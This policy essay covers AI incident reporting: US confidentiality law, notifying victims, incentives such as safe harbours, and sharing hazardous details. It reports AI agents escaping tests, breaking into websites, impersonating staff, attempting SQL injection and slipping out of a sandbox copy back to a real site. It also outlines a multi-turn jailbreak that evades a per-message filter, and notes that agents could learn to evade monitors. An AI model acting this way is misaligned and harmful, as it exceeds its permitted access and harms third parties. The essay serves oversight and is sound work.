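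The 2022 law also covers voluntary reports to CISA, but not reports to MITRE, SAFE or the Frontier Model Forum. Its reporting duty depends on a rule that CISA has not finished. The rule was still awaiting White House review on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Some of the law's protections refer to that rule, so a cautious company might not rely on them yet.

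Both laws exempt the reports they cover from federal and state public-records laws, including the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. MITRE and the Linux Foundation are private bodies, so the Act does not apply to them, though it could apply to a copy of a report they gave to an agency. If a developer told NIST about something like the visa applications, neither law would clearly exempt the report. NIST could still withhold confidential commercial information under a general exemption in the Act, but might have to defend that decision in court.

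**Sharing between agencies.** The 2015 Act keeps very little confidential from other parts of the government. Indicators sent through the Department of Homeland Security's automated system go to all seven "appropriate Federal entities" listed in the U.S. Code, including the departments of Justice and Defense. These entities may use the information only for listed purposes, including prosecuting computer fraud. The Act also prevents governments from using an indicator to regulate a company's "lawful activities", but a regulator could argue that this protection doesn't cover breaking into another company, because doing so is unlawful.

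When a company shares information electronically with the government, the Act generally protects it from lawsuits over the sharing only if it uses the Homeland Security process. The president can designate another agency to run a second process, but not the Defense Department or the NSA. The October practices invite companies to notify the NSA, and a defence official is designing the White House task force's process. A developer that emailed the NSA or that official directly could therefore have less protection than one that went through CISA.

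The 2022 law will also limit the confidentiality that an independent custodian inside the government can promise. Once the rule takes effect, any federal agency that receives a cyber incident report must give it to CISA within 24 hours. CISA must respect any stricter confidentiality duties that bind the first agency, but it will still have the report. A hub at NIST therefore could not promise a developer that no other agency would receive its report of a break-in by its agent.

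When CISA passes information from mandatory reports to infrastructure companies or the public, it must anonymise "the victim who reported". That wording suits ordinary cyberattacks. It would protect Hugging Face if Hugging Face reported the breach, but it would not clearly hide OpenAI's name, because OpenAI was not the victim.

Companies also talk to officials informally. The Frontier Model Forum describes voluntary briefings on topics such as early findings from a company's own red-teaming, where the two sides agree on what is useful to share. These talks can be quick and candid, but an official's promise of confidentiality does not create an exemption from public-records law or bind another agency.

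**Disclosure to investors and victims.** A confidential report does not cancel a company's other duties to disclose. Securities law requires listed companies to tell investors about events that matter to the value of their shares, and every US state requires companies to notify people whose personal data was exposed in a breach. The duty to investors will apply to more AI developers as they go public. Anthropic filed for a public share offering in October 2026. Hoefer's point that a candid report records what a company knew and when also applies to shareholders' lawsuits.

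Such disclosures can reveal the source of a report even if they don't quote it. In the six-developer example, A might tell its investors that a test had gone wrong in March. Anyone who had read the custodian's warning could then link it to A.

**Leaks and breaches.** The 2015 Act calls for sanctions against officials who knowingly misuse the information, and the 2022 law sets a minimum security standard for CISA's reports, but neither can make a leaked report secret again. A collection of reports on how agents escape would interest both criminals and competitors, and some of its technical details would be dangerous in themselves.

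### Telling victims without exposing the analysis

Secrecy can leave people unaware that an AI system has harmed them. OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia that its agent had entered the Medicare portal. If it had filed a confidential report in Washington on the first day, Australia would not have found out any sooner unless someone passed the report on. Secrecy can also keep incident records from insurers and courts. Hoefer writes that insurers could use these records to learn which controls reduce risk, and courts could use them to distinguish foreseeable failures from new ones.

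Supporters of confidentiality can answer that a company should disclose the facts of an event and keep only its candid analysis confidential. The 2022 law does roughly this by shielding the report but leaving the underlying records open to discovery. But it does not require the company to volunteer those records, so victims would also need a right to be notified promptly.

The false homicide tip that Anthropic's model sent to the Philadelphia police is a good test of the division between facts and analysis, because the victim of the incident is easy to identify. The police needed to know that the tip was false, when the model sent it, and whether it had sent others, so that they could stop investigating and correct their files. They did not need Anthropic's theory of why the model sent it, so the division works well up to this point.

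The question the police actually raised, why Anthropic had taken about two months to detect and report the tip, is a harder case. Suppose an engineer had noticed a strange entry in the logs in August and dismissed it. The entry and the date she saw it are facts, while her later judgement that the monitoring was badly designed is analysis. If she mentioned the August entry only in an interview for the confidential report, the company could give September as its official date of detection, which would mislead the police.

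A person falsely accused in such a tip would have a stronger interest in obtaining the analysis. To win a lawsuit, they might need to show that the company had been careless. They could demand the logs and question the engineer under oath, but they would have to pay their own expert to work out what the company already understood. Supporters of confidentiality would reply that, without protection, the company might never have written the analysis down. That is plausible, but it would not help the person accused.

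In this case, a custodian could not have kept a promise to hide Anthropic's identity from the police, who had to know whose model had contacted them and were free to tell reporters. Protecting the company's analysis would have required a new law or a strong claim of legal privilege. Neither the 2015 Act nor the 2022 law would clearly cover a false tip, because it is not an intrusion into a computer system.

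A law of this kind could reduce disputes by listing the facts that a company must give to victims. The list could include what the system did and when, what information it used or exposed, and what the company has done since. It should also include the date an employee first saw evidence of the event, because a company that wanted to hide a delay would be tempted to treat that date as part of its analysis.

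## What would induce companies to report

A company that discovers an incident in its own systems has to decide whether to tell anyone. This is true even when the law requires a report, because a regulator often cannot find out about an incident the company doesn't disclose.

### The reporting decision

A company gains from reporting when

L + (q × P) > C + D

- L is the value of the lessons the company receives in return for reporting.
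- q is the chance that the event would surface anyway.
- P is the penalty the company avoids by reporting, such as a fine for concealment or the loss of customers who learn of a cover-up.
- C is the cost of reporting, mainly the time of engineers and lawyers.
- D is the added expected liability, meaning the extra fines and damages the company can expect to pay because it reported.

Suppose a developer's agent escapes from a test, logs in to another company's server and leaves without changing anything. In this invented example, the lessons gained from reporting are worth $50,000, the penalty for concealment is $2 million, and there is a 10% chance that the event would surface anyway. Reporting is therefore worth $250,000 to the developer, made up of $50,000 in lessons and $200,000 in expected penalties avoided. But reporting costs $100,000 and adds $400,000 in expected liability, for a total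 of $500,000. The developer would lose $250,000 by reporting, so it does not report.

The table changes one thing at a time. Its figures are invented too.

| Incentive | Term it changes | Left side | Right side | Does the developer report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $250,000 | $500,000 | No |
| Immunity or a safe harbour | D falls to $100,000 | $250,000 | $200,000 | Yes |
| Fuller access to pooled findings | L rises to $150,000 | $350,000 | $500,000 | No |
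| Insurance discount or procurement advantage worth $100,000 | Adds to the left side | $350,000 | $500,000 | No |
| Short form | C falls to $20,000 | $250,000 | $420,000 | No |
| Heavier penalty for concealment | P rises to $6 million | $650,000 | $500,000 | Yes |
| Better tracing of agents | q rises to 30% | $650,000 | $500,000 | Yes |

Weak incentives can work together. With the pooled findings, the discount and the short form, the developer would compare $450,000 with $420,000 and report.

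Different figures would change which incentives succeed, but the effect of a penalty always depends on the chance of exposure. If that chance were 1%, as it might be for a failed escape, tripling the penalty to $6 million would add only $40,000 to the left side, and the developer would still not report. A safe harbour alone would not be enough either. Combined with the short form and fuller access to findings, it would be enough, with $170,000 on the left side and $120,000 on the right.

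The table also simplifies liability. If a victim is going to expose the event anyway, most of the lawsuits will come whether or not the developer reports, so D shrinks as q grows. The developer therefore has two reasons to report an intrusion that its victim has probably noticed.

The inequality omits the benefit to other companies. If the report would save them $5 million, filing it would benefit society overall, but the developer would still lose $250,000. Incentives are one way to make reporting worthwhile for the developer too.

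### Who proposes which incentive

Several proposals would reduce liability. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* recommends protecting companies from legal liability for taking part in a reporting scheme. Representative Moran's bill offers limited immunity, which would not cover evidence that officials obtained independently. The safe harbour for pilots goes further, because a pilot who reports to ASRS in time can avoid a fine even if the FAA learned of the mistake from someone else. If a victim had already complained about a developer, Moran's immunity would help the developer little because officials would have the victim's evidence, but a safe harbour like the pilots' could still help.

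The White House may be moving in this direction. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says that the Super Intelligence Force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. This would soften the task force's October warning about late notification. But Emergent is a software vendor, so its news page is weak evidence. Even if the report is accurate, companies could not rely on the task force's advice until the agencies promised to follow it.

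The 2024 proposal by Croxton and colleagues for a reporting hub at NIST would reward companies mainly with pooled findings, giving contributors earlier or fuller access to other reports. MITRE's exchange works on a similar principle. This gives companies a reason to report only if those that don't contribute receive less, so the custodian has to withhold some safety information from companies that could use it, including start-ups that have had no incidents to report. The custodian could avoid the worst results by sending urgent warnings to everyone and reserving detailed analysis for contributors.

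*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also suggests something like a bond for voluntary schemes. Each developer would pay a sum before joining and get it back in stages if it took part in good faith. This would give it a reason to keep participating after its first embarrassing incident. However, the custodian would have to judge good faith, which could be difficult because a developer that reports nothing for a year may have been careful, failed to notice incidents or hidden them.

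Insurers could reward reporting with lower premiums. Wei and Heim list estimating risks for insurance policies among the uses of incident data. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, writes that insurers paid for Lloyd's Register because they needed to know which ships were likely to sink, and that fire insurers funded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical devices. Those insurers had a strong interest in safety because they paid for the losses. An insurer of AI companies would have the same interest only if its customers could be held liable for what their agents do. The insurer might also raise the premium of a company that reported ten near misses, unless the insurer had promised to judge the company by how it fixed the problems.

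A government buying AI services could similarly favour suppliers that report, or make reporting a condition of the contract. Advocates of incident reporting have said much less about procurement than about liability. A contract requirement would affect only companies that want government business, but an agency could add one without a new law from Congress.

Short forms, which Croxton and colleagues also want, are the cheapest incentive to provide. But they may not save companies much money if most of the expense comes from lawyers reviewing each sentence. They can also omit details that the custodian needs and then has to ask for later.

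Moran's bill would let the Commerce Department fine developers that fail to report incidents. Because such fines punish a company for hiding incidents it knows about, they can discourage it from looking for them. A legislature could counter this by also requiring companies to monitor their agents and keep the logs.

Raising the chance of exposure makes any penalty more effective. Croxton and colleagues suggest protecting employees who report to the hub, on the model of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have stopped employers from blocking or punishing disclosures to the government. Managers take a bigger risk by hiding an incident if they know that an engineer can safely report it. Outsiders can also expose incidents. *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) describes researchers who found undisclosed attacks on Australian government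 sites, an American data site and the University of New Mexico. An agent that fails to leave its test environment, unlike one that breaks into websites, usually leaves no traces for outsiders to find.

### Companies that use AI

A deployer, meaning a business that runs an AI agent, has different reasons to report or keep quiet. It did not train the model, so it may be able to blame its supplier. Jer Crane of PocketOS published a detailed account of how an agent deleted his company's database, and he spent much of it criticising the hosting company and the tools his firm used. A report can support such a deployer's complaint or claim for compensation, and it may also be the quickest way to get help.

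A hospital or bank that uses a developer's AI system might feel less free to report an incident than the developer would. Its patients or customers could sue it, however much the developer was to blame, and it may depend on the developer for a service it cannot easily replace. Small firms also have fewer staff to write a report and may not know what went wrong. Short forms and technical help would therefore matter more to many deployers than to OpenAI or Google. Warnings about the model they use would also matter more, because deployers cannot produce these themselves.

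Reports from deployers matter most when the developer cannot see what happens. Matias and Zhang argue that open models and AI agents urgently need independent incident reporting. By early 2026, people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents, and half of the downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments. Researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. When a company runs an open model on its own computers, the developer has no logs of what the model did. Fining developers that conceal incidents cannot reveal these incidents, because only the deployer knows about them.

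### Outside evaluators

Developers hire outside evaluators to test their models, and an evaluator may cause an incident through its own mistake. Reporting the incident can embarrass both the evaluator and its client. A contract may also forbid the evaluator from describing an unreleased model. But evaluators sell careful testing, so one that hides an incident and is later found out could lose more business than one that admits it.

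*Addressing Recent Incidents*, by the commercial evaluator Irregular, describes such a mistake. Irregular's engineers invented a company for models to attack inside a simulated network. They usually checked that an invented name did not belong to a real company or website, but this time they missed a little-known domain with the same name. The test environment had internet access, and in a few runs models tried to get into the real domain, although nobody had told them to leave the simulation. Other evaluators could learn from this without knowing which developer's models were involved.

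A government evaluator has no clients to lose, though it still needs developers to give it access to their models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a report on its own tests after agents went beyond their permitted scope in July 2026. It found 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them, and most came from one sustained stretch of activity by a single agent. The institute notified the code-sharing site GitHub and other affected organisations, and planned an outside review. An evaluator's willingness to report would depend partly on how a scheme counts these events, because a fine for each of 19 actions would deter reporting much more than a fine for one incident.

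Evaluators also need to know who is responsible for reporting. If the developer and evaluator each assume the other will do it, nobody may warn the victim. Requiring both to report would give each a reason to be candid, since an evaluator that stays silent to please a client would risk contradicting the client's own report.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

In a GovAI brief on incident reporting published on 18 September 2026, Zaheed Kara notes that several jurisdictions already had reporting requirements, yet the public learned of the year's incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the companies their agents had breached. He concludes that existing rules neither reliably uncover incidents nor ensure that anyone learns from them.

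The brief uses the Hugging Face breach to show gaps in California and EU rules. California did not require a report. EU authorities received one, but EU rules do not require an independent external investigation or make developers routinely share lessons with the rest of the industry. OpenAI voluntarily allowed an investigation, which identified concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because its scope was limited.

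| GovAI's recommendation | Problem it would address |
|---|---|
| 1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses | State laws mostly wait until someone has died or been injured |
| 2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use | Many of the 2026 breakouts happened during tests, and lawyers dispute whether the EU's rules cover these |
| 3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | The company involved can decide how much investigators see |
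| 4. Require more reliable ways to attribute agents | Victims may not know whose agent attacked them |
| 5. Specify what data frontier developers must preserve | Investigators cannot reconstruct an event without records |
| 6. Pilot safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports | Companies fear that a report will increase their liability |
| 7. Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and ensure that the industry shares the lessons | A report by itself does not prevent a repeat |

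The sixth recommendation lowers D, and the fourth raises q because a victim is more likely to identify the developer's agent. Some of the other recommendations make reporting more burdensome. An independent investigation takes staff time and may produce evidence that a plaintiff could use, so a company might avoid reporting an event that would trigger one. The safe harbour would have to offset this deterrent.

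GovAI's brief proposes combining reporting duties with protections, whereas pilots report to ASRS voluntarily. Under the brief's proposals, a company could receive leniency for a report that the law already required. This may be worthwhile for near misses, because an agency is unlikely to discover them without the company's help.

California may have to address some of the same gaps. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a law that trusts companies to manage risks and disclose evidence, while giving government bodies the power to check what they disclose. The state will need to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and to decide how to sort the reports it receives. A safe harbour would bring in more reports only if staff had time to read them.

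### Objections to safe harbours

Critics can object that a safe harbour would excuse negligence. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that the recent testing failures came from faulty test environments, which cybersecurity standards several years old could have prevented, and not from models outsmarting the people overseeing them. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, argues that describing the agents in the Hugging Face breach as having "gone rogue" obscures OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made the breach possible. Agents are trained to persist, and OpenAI gave these agents considerable freedom to choose how to complete the task. If both are right, a broad safe harbour would spare companies the consequences of ordinary carelessness.

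Thallam does not oppose reporting; the question is what protection should come with it. He co-wrote the 2024 hub proposal with three others and thinks Congress could plausibly create a reporting regime.

Another objection is that companies already owe some of these disclosures. OpenAI, for instance, owed Australia a prompt warning about the Medicare portal. Giving a company leniency for warning a victim rewards it for something it should do anyway, and may encourage companies to delay warnings until the government offers something in return.

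The events of 2026 make leniency harder to defend politically. Fischer and Presta write that companies usually bear no responsibility when their agents break out and hack others. A legislator could reasonably ask why companies that have faced so few consequences need more protection. A company that expects no penalty also gains nothing from a promise to waive one. Developers do face some risk, including a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach, but a safe harbour from regulators would not protect them from that lawsuit.

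Supporters can answer many of these objections by limiting the protection:

- It could cover only reports filed soon after discovery, which would exclude a company that waited a month.
- It could exclude deliberate or reckless conduct and repeated failures, much as ASRS does.
- It could reduce fines without affecting victims' right to prompt notice or compensation.
- It could depend on repairs, using the plans and follow-up checks in GovAI's seventh recommendation.
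- It could expire unless legislators renewed it, which suits GovAI's proposal for a pilot.

These limits would separate some cases fairly well. Irregular's engineers normally checked their invented names and missed one, which looks inadvertent. A company that ignored staff warnings about an insecure test would have a weaker claim. The Hugging Face breach would be harder to classify, because OpenAI deliberately switched off safeguards for the test but did not intend the agents to leave it. An agency would have to decide whether the remaining precautions were reasonable, and a company would have to report without knowing for certain what the agency would decide.

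Protection with too many exceptions would not induce companies to report. If it depends on an argument about negligence, a cautious lawyer will assume that the company might lose. A narrower rule could be more dependable. It would give companies full protection from regulatory penalties for near misses they report on time, but no automatic protection once an agent has harmed someone. Near misses leave no victims to compensate, and penalties are least likely to bring them to light. The rule would still need an exception for deliberate misconduct, because a company that knowingly took a serious risk should not be excused just because no one happened to be harmed.

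### Reports published without protection

Some organisations have described their failures without any safe harbour. For example, Trajectory Labs, which evaluates AI models, and the research organisation Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and runs benchmarks, both published accounts of the same events on 13 November 2026.

According to Neely, Trajectory gave AI agents an impossible task in October and told them never to give up. The agents searched Epoch's live website for benchmark answers that did not exist. They probed for hidden parts of the site, impersonated Epoch staff by name and job title, and attempted an SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands where a website expects ordinary text. Trajectory then redirected them to a local copy of the site. The agents worked out that it was a copy, found the real site's IP address and returned to the real site twice.

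Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* counts three events and says the agents accessed no private data. Trajectory's account covered its own failures in detail, including a gap in oversight when a manager went on medical leave. Epoch proposed that evaluators should, at minimum, get informed consent before a test, monitor it actively, and report fully afterwards.

Neely thinks the certainty that the other party would publish put more pressure on each organisation than any law did. In the inequality, q was close to one. Trajectory could not have kept the events secret, so reporting added little to its liability and helped it explain itself. Epoch had even less to fear because it was the target, so only Trajectory's report was a confession.

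Neely concedes that two reports are limited evidence and that both organisations had reputational reasons to be open. The reports show that an organisation can publish a useful account without immunity, at least when nobody has suffered serious harm. They cannot show how often organisations report, because an evaluator that had a similar incident and kept quiet would not appear in the sample. They are also weak evidence of what a large developer facing an expensive lawsuit would do.

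The reports by Irregular and AISI were also voluntary, but they too concern tests that reached outside systems, where someone else might have noticed. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* may be better evidence that a company is willing to report what outsiders could not see. OpenAI published it in September 2026 with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour the company had observed in its models over the previous six months. However, OpenAI chose which cases to publish and was already under pressure after the Hugging Face breach.

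The custodian could design a pilot safe harbour to provide better evidence. The pilot could protect reports of one type of near miss, and the custodian could compare their number and detail with those of reports on similar events outside the pilot. A rise in reports might only mean that agents were escaping more often, so independent auditors could check a sample of companies' logs before and after the pilot began to see what share of the logged near misses the companies had reported.

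## Handling hazardous technical details in reports

Some details in an incident report could help a reader cause harm. If a researcher finds a way to make a chatbot assist with a chemical weapon, the developer needs her exact prompts to reproduce and fix the problem, but a criminal could use the same prompts. The custodian therefore has to decide who receives which details, and when.

### What makes a detail hazardous

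A hazardous detail is one that would help a reader cause harm. For jailbreak research, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) distinguishes information that "merely documents a weakness" from information that makes the weakness materially easier to exploit by reducing the effort, expertise or resources an attacker needs. The percentage of harmful requests that a model answered usually only documents a weakness, whereas a working prompt saves an attacker nearly all the work.

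Other details are embarrassing or commercially sensitive but not hazardous. Suppose the report on the chatbot also includes the fact that the developer ignored the researcher's first email for three weeks, along with a description of how the developer trained the model. The ignored email would embarrass the company but wouldn't help an attacker. The training method might help a competitor, so the custodian may have good reason to protect it as a trade secret, though not as a danger to the public.

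Hazardous details are mainly of four kinds:

- ways round a model's safeguards
- software weaknesses that nobody has fixed, including any that an agent used to leave a test environment
- results showing what a model can do in biology or chemistry, and some of the tasks testers used to find out
- descriptions of a company's defences, such as its access controls and staff vetting, which *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns could help a malicious insider

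A report can also be hazardous even if it contains no instructions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) uses the term "attention hazard" for the risk that a report gives someone the idea of misusing AI in a particular way.

### Methods for limiting who learns what

Existing systems and proposals use seven methods, often in combination:

- **Restricted fields.** The form keeps hazardous details apart from the rest. FLARE-AI's full design does this by keeping technical details out of the version for incident databases. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends a confidential annex for details about insider threats.
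- **Graded access.** Different readers receive different amounts of detail. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) suggests separate levels for the public, for people who need to reproduce an incident, and for courts.
- **Sharing labels.** The sender marks how far a recipient may pass the information on, as with the traffic light labels in CISA's playbook.
- **Vetted recipients.** Only approved organisations receive the details, as in MITRE's exchange and the Frontier Model Forum's agreement.
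- **Delayed release.** The details stay private until a fix exists or a deadline passes. When Anthropic finds weaknesses in other organisations' software, it aims to publish details after 30 days for serious ones and 45 days for others, or after a patch comes out.
- **Classified handling.** The government restricts the information to people with security clearance. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, suggest the US Energy Department as a possible custodian partly because its laboratories can run classified tests of AI.
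- **Publishing the lesson without the method.** SAFE's draft would turn confidential reports into public tests and defensive guidance. The MLCommons rules allow public reports to include overall results, broad categories of attack and sanitised examples.

The stronger methods also exclude people who could help. Few engineers at AI companies have security clearance, so classifying a jailbreak might keep it from the people who could block it.

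### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Forum published its tiers in March 2025, after discussions with experts. The tiers cover evaluations of what AI models can do in biology, including automated tests, red-teaming and uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task. Evaluators should share information more widely only when they are highly confident that doing so will not create a hazard.

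| Tier | Who may see it | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question; scientific field; methods in outline; participants' expertise; models tested\*; example tasks\*; method of analysis\*; main findings\*; methods and results for public benchmarks; limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers | Full accounts of how an attack might unfold\*; detailed methods; detailed interpretation of results\*; techniques for improving the model's performance\* |
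| 3 | Those who must guard against the risk, such as the developer and sometimes government agencies | Specific weaknesses in a model\*; training data; private datasets |

Eight of the 18 items have an asterisk, which means that their tier may depend on the results. For example, a public report normally names the model, but it should leave the name out if that would lead attackers to an especially vulnerable model. Evaluators may share a specific weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a preset period such as 12 months.

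One drawback of this flexibility is that omissions can reveal information. If a company names the model in nine reports and leaves the name out of the tenth, readers may guess that the tenth evaluation went badly. The public may also learn least about the most dangerous models. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that when a model crosses a danger threshold, researchers may publish little more than the model's overall risk level. Some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model cannot do something dangerous, since outsiders need to be able to check the claim and the details are of little use to attackers.

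Many of the experts wanted evaluators to publish the techniques they use to improve a model's performance, because other researchers need these to reproduce the results. But the experts did not reach a consensus on making the techniques public, so the Forum put them in Tier 2.

The Forum planned to refine the tiers but had listed no revised version among its publications by the end of July 2026. It has published other briefs on AI and biology since the tiers, covering risk thresholds, safeguards and agents that use biological tools. No public account shows how consistently its members apply the tiers. Their general agreement lets them tell each other about dangerous capabilities, which covers part of Tier 2 but leaves out governments and outside researchers. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks noted that government and industry had no established mechanism for sharing information about biological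 risks from AI.

The tiers were also designed for planned evaluations. A custodian could sort an incident report in a similar way, but an incident may reveal a weakness before anyone has decided who should hear about it.

### Coordinated disclosure to government

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) proposed a system for warning the US government about "dual-use capabilities". These are abilities, such as finding weaknesses in software, that could seriously threaten security or public safety but may also help defenders. O'Brien and colleagues interviewed 66 experts to develop the design. They wanted to give defenders as much time as possible to prepare before attackers both know about a capability and have access to a model with it.

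The system would work in four steps:

1. A "finder" discovers the capability. This could be a developer, a hired evaluator, an independent researcher or a government tester.
2. The finder reports it to a coordinator, preferably a government office.
3. The coordinator sorts the reports and sends the important ones to a working group for that type of risk, led by an agency with relevant expertise.
4. The "defenders" in the group check the finding and respond. They include agencies, AI companies and others, such as firms that make DNA to order.

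Each report would identify the model and its developer, state how sensitive the information is, and describe the computing power used in training, the safeguards, and the evaluations and their results. It would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training techniques, which are commercially sensitive and could help a thief build a competing system.

O'Brien and colleagues want Congress to require reports from developers and to protect the companies and whistleblowers that file them. They considered placing the coordinator in the Energy Department, CISA, the AI Safety Institute at NIST, or the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls within the Commerce Department. They estimate that 15 staff could handle 100 to 1,000 reports a year for about $8 million. That is $8,000 to $80,000 per report, which is reasonable for a few serious findings but too expensive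 for thousands of near misses.

The coordinator would also need a shared scale of urgency. O'Brien and colleagues point out that one official might call a capability "high" risk if it could be expected to cause ten deaths, while another might reserve the word for 1,000 or more. They suggest adapting a system CISA uses to sort software weaknesses by the response they need, from tracking to immediate action.

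In one of their scenarios, a developer discovers partway through training that its model has become much better at attacking critical infrastructure. The coordinator tells CISA, which confirms the finding and alerts the National Security Council, while the developer tightens its security. Agencies then use the model to find weaknesses in infrastructure so that operators can fix them. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model, but its attacks have little effect.

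Recent experience suggests repairs could take longer than this. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had used its models to find and report 5,087 weaknesses in 680 open-source projects, but knew of patches for only 629 of those weaknesses. Some of the reports may have been recent, and some maintainers may have fixed weaknesses without telling Anthropic. Even so, an early warning is of limited use if defenders receive more findings than they can act on.

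Congress has not created the coordinator. *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security*, by Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, later recommended the Bureau of Industry and Security for the role. The bureau collected some reports from developers under a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Representative Moran's bill would revive part of the idea by requiring some developers to report dangerous capabilities to the Commerce Department.

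Companies can also warn the government voluntarily. After the dispute over the Fable 5 jailbreak, Anthropic said it would give selected government partners more early access to models that significantly advance capabilities, according to Quartz (2026). Early access could give officials time to prepare, but the commitment covers only one company's models and does not provide a reporting channel for independent researchers.

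### One report in three versions

Suppose a university researcher tests a chatbot that normally refuses to help with chemical weapons. She finds that it answers 17 of 20 forbidden requests when she spreads each one over a long conversation, because its filter checks each message separately. The developer ignores her first email for three weeks, so she reports the problem to a custodian. The custodian contacts the developer, which fixes the filter 12 days later.

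The custodian could prepare three versions of her report:

| Detail | Affected developer, immediately | Vetted peers, immediately | Public, after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Yes | No | Yes |
| Exact conversations | Yes | No | No |
| The chatbot's answers | Only those needed to judge the danger | No | No |
| How the method works | In full | In outline | One sentence about the filter |
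| How well it works | 17 of 20 requests | "Most requests" | "High severity" |
| How the developer responded | Already knows | No | Ignored an email for three weeks, then took 12 days to fix the filter |

The developer can replay the conversations, find out why the filter failed and test the fix. Peers can check whether their own filters have the same flaw and write their own tests, though they cannot replay the conversations. The public learns that a safeguard failed, how serious the failure was and how slowly the company reacted. Customers can also ask other companies whether their filters check whole conversations.

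The public cannot verify that the severity was high, because the evidence is in the chatbot's answers. The lesson also reveals part of the method, since anyone who reads that the filter missed long conversations knows what to try on other chatbots. That is a reason to delay the public version until peers have had time to check their filters.

The Forum's tiers would generally be stricter. Before the fix, they would let the custodian tell the wider trusted network that a model had a weakness, without naming the model or the method. This protects the first developer's users, but peers could do little with the warning. If the researcher had found the same weakness in a second company's chatbot, that company should receive the full version too.

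### Weaknesses without a single owner

A jailbreak often works on several companies' models, and no single company can fix all of those models. Recipients rarely pass reports on, so a researcher who wants to warn a dozen organisations could spend a day or more filling in forms, according to Zhu and colleagues.

Contracts can make it harder for researchers to warn others about a flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the confidentiality agreements in companies' bounty programmes to let researchers warn governments and other affected developers. Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 requires no such agreement and already allows researchers to warn other developers. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposes an AI Disclosure Coordination Center that would send each report to everyone who can help fix the flaw.

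A coordinator would still have to decide when to publish. If ten companies' models have the same weakness and the coordinator waits for all of them to fix it, the slowest company can keep the public uninformed indefinitely. If the coordinator publishes after the first fix, attackers learn what to try on the other nine companies' models. A fixed deadline gives every company a reason to hurry, but it puts users at risk if their company misses it. The coordinator could reduce that risk by publishing only the general lesson at the deadline and keeping the prompts that exploit the weakness private for longer.

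Openly released models are harder to protect because people run copies on their own computers. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, so a rule that delays the release of technical details "until a fix exists" does not work well. The old copies would still be just as vulnerable after 12 months.

For these models, it makes more sense to ask whether the potential targets are ready. In the second scenario by O'Brien and colleagues, researchers find that a new version of a biological design tool could help someone create a dangerous pathogen. The government responds partly by working with DNA suppliers to screen orders better and by speeding up vaccine development, which would help even if an attacker already had the tool. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest restricting access to the tool, but that works only until someone obtains a copy.

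### A store worth stealing

A custodian with hundreds of working jailbreaks and unfixed software weaknesses would be a valuable target for criminals and foreign intelligence agencies. O'Brien and colleagues propose limiting the damage from a theft by having the coordinator collect only the information it needs to sort reports. They also want it to follow government security standards and classify information by sensitivity. FLARE-AI avoids a central store by default.

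Storing less detail also makes reports harder to check. If only the developer has the exact prompts, the custodian cannot test the developer's claim that a jailbreak is trivial. As a compromise, the custodian could encrypt the prompts, store them separately from the rest of the report, and delete them once an independent tester had confirmed the repair. The custodian would have to keep them longer for open models, which might never be completely repaired.

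AI systems may also read the reports. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends that companies consider this when deciding what to redact. An agent that read how a monitor caught an earlier agent might be able to avoid the same monitor. A developer can try to keep such a report out of its own models' training data and away from its agents, but it can't control whether other companies' models see the report once it is public.

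### Secrecy as a pretext

A company can call an embarrassing detail hazardous, and outsiders can't easily dispute this without seeing the detail. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote the rules of Anthropic's main bounty programme, which bar participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without the company's consent. Some caution makes sense because a jailbreak fixed by one company may still work on another's model. But an indefinite ban hides how often the safeguards failed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping full prompts and harmful answers confidential but letting researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period.

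People may also disagree in good faith about what is hazardous. The Fable 5 jailbreak let the model write "proofs of concept", according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). These programs demonstrate a software weakness. Security teams often use them to understand and fix the weakness, but an attacker could use them too. Even with a shared severity scale, someone would have to decide what to withhold.

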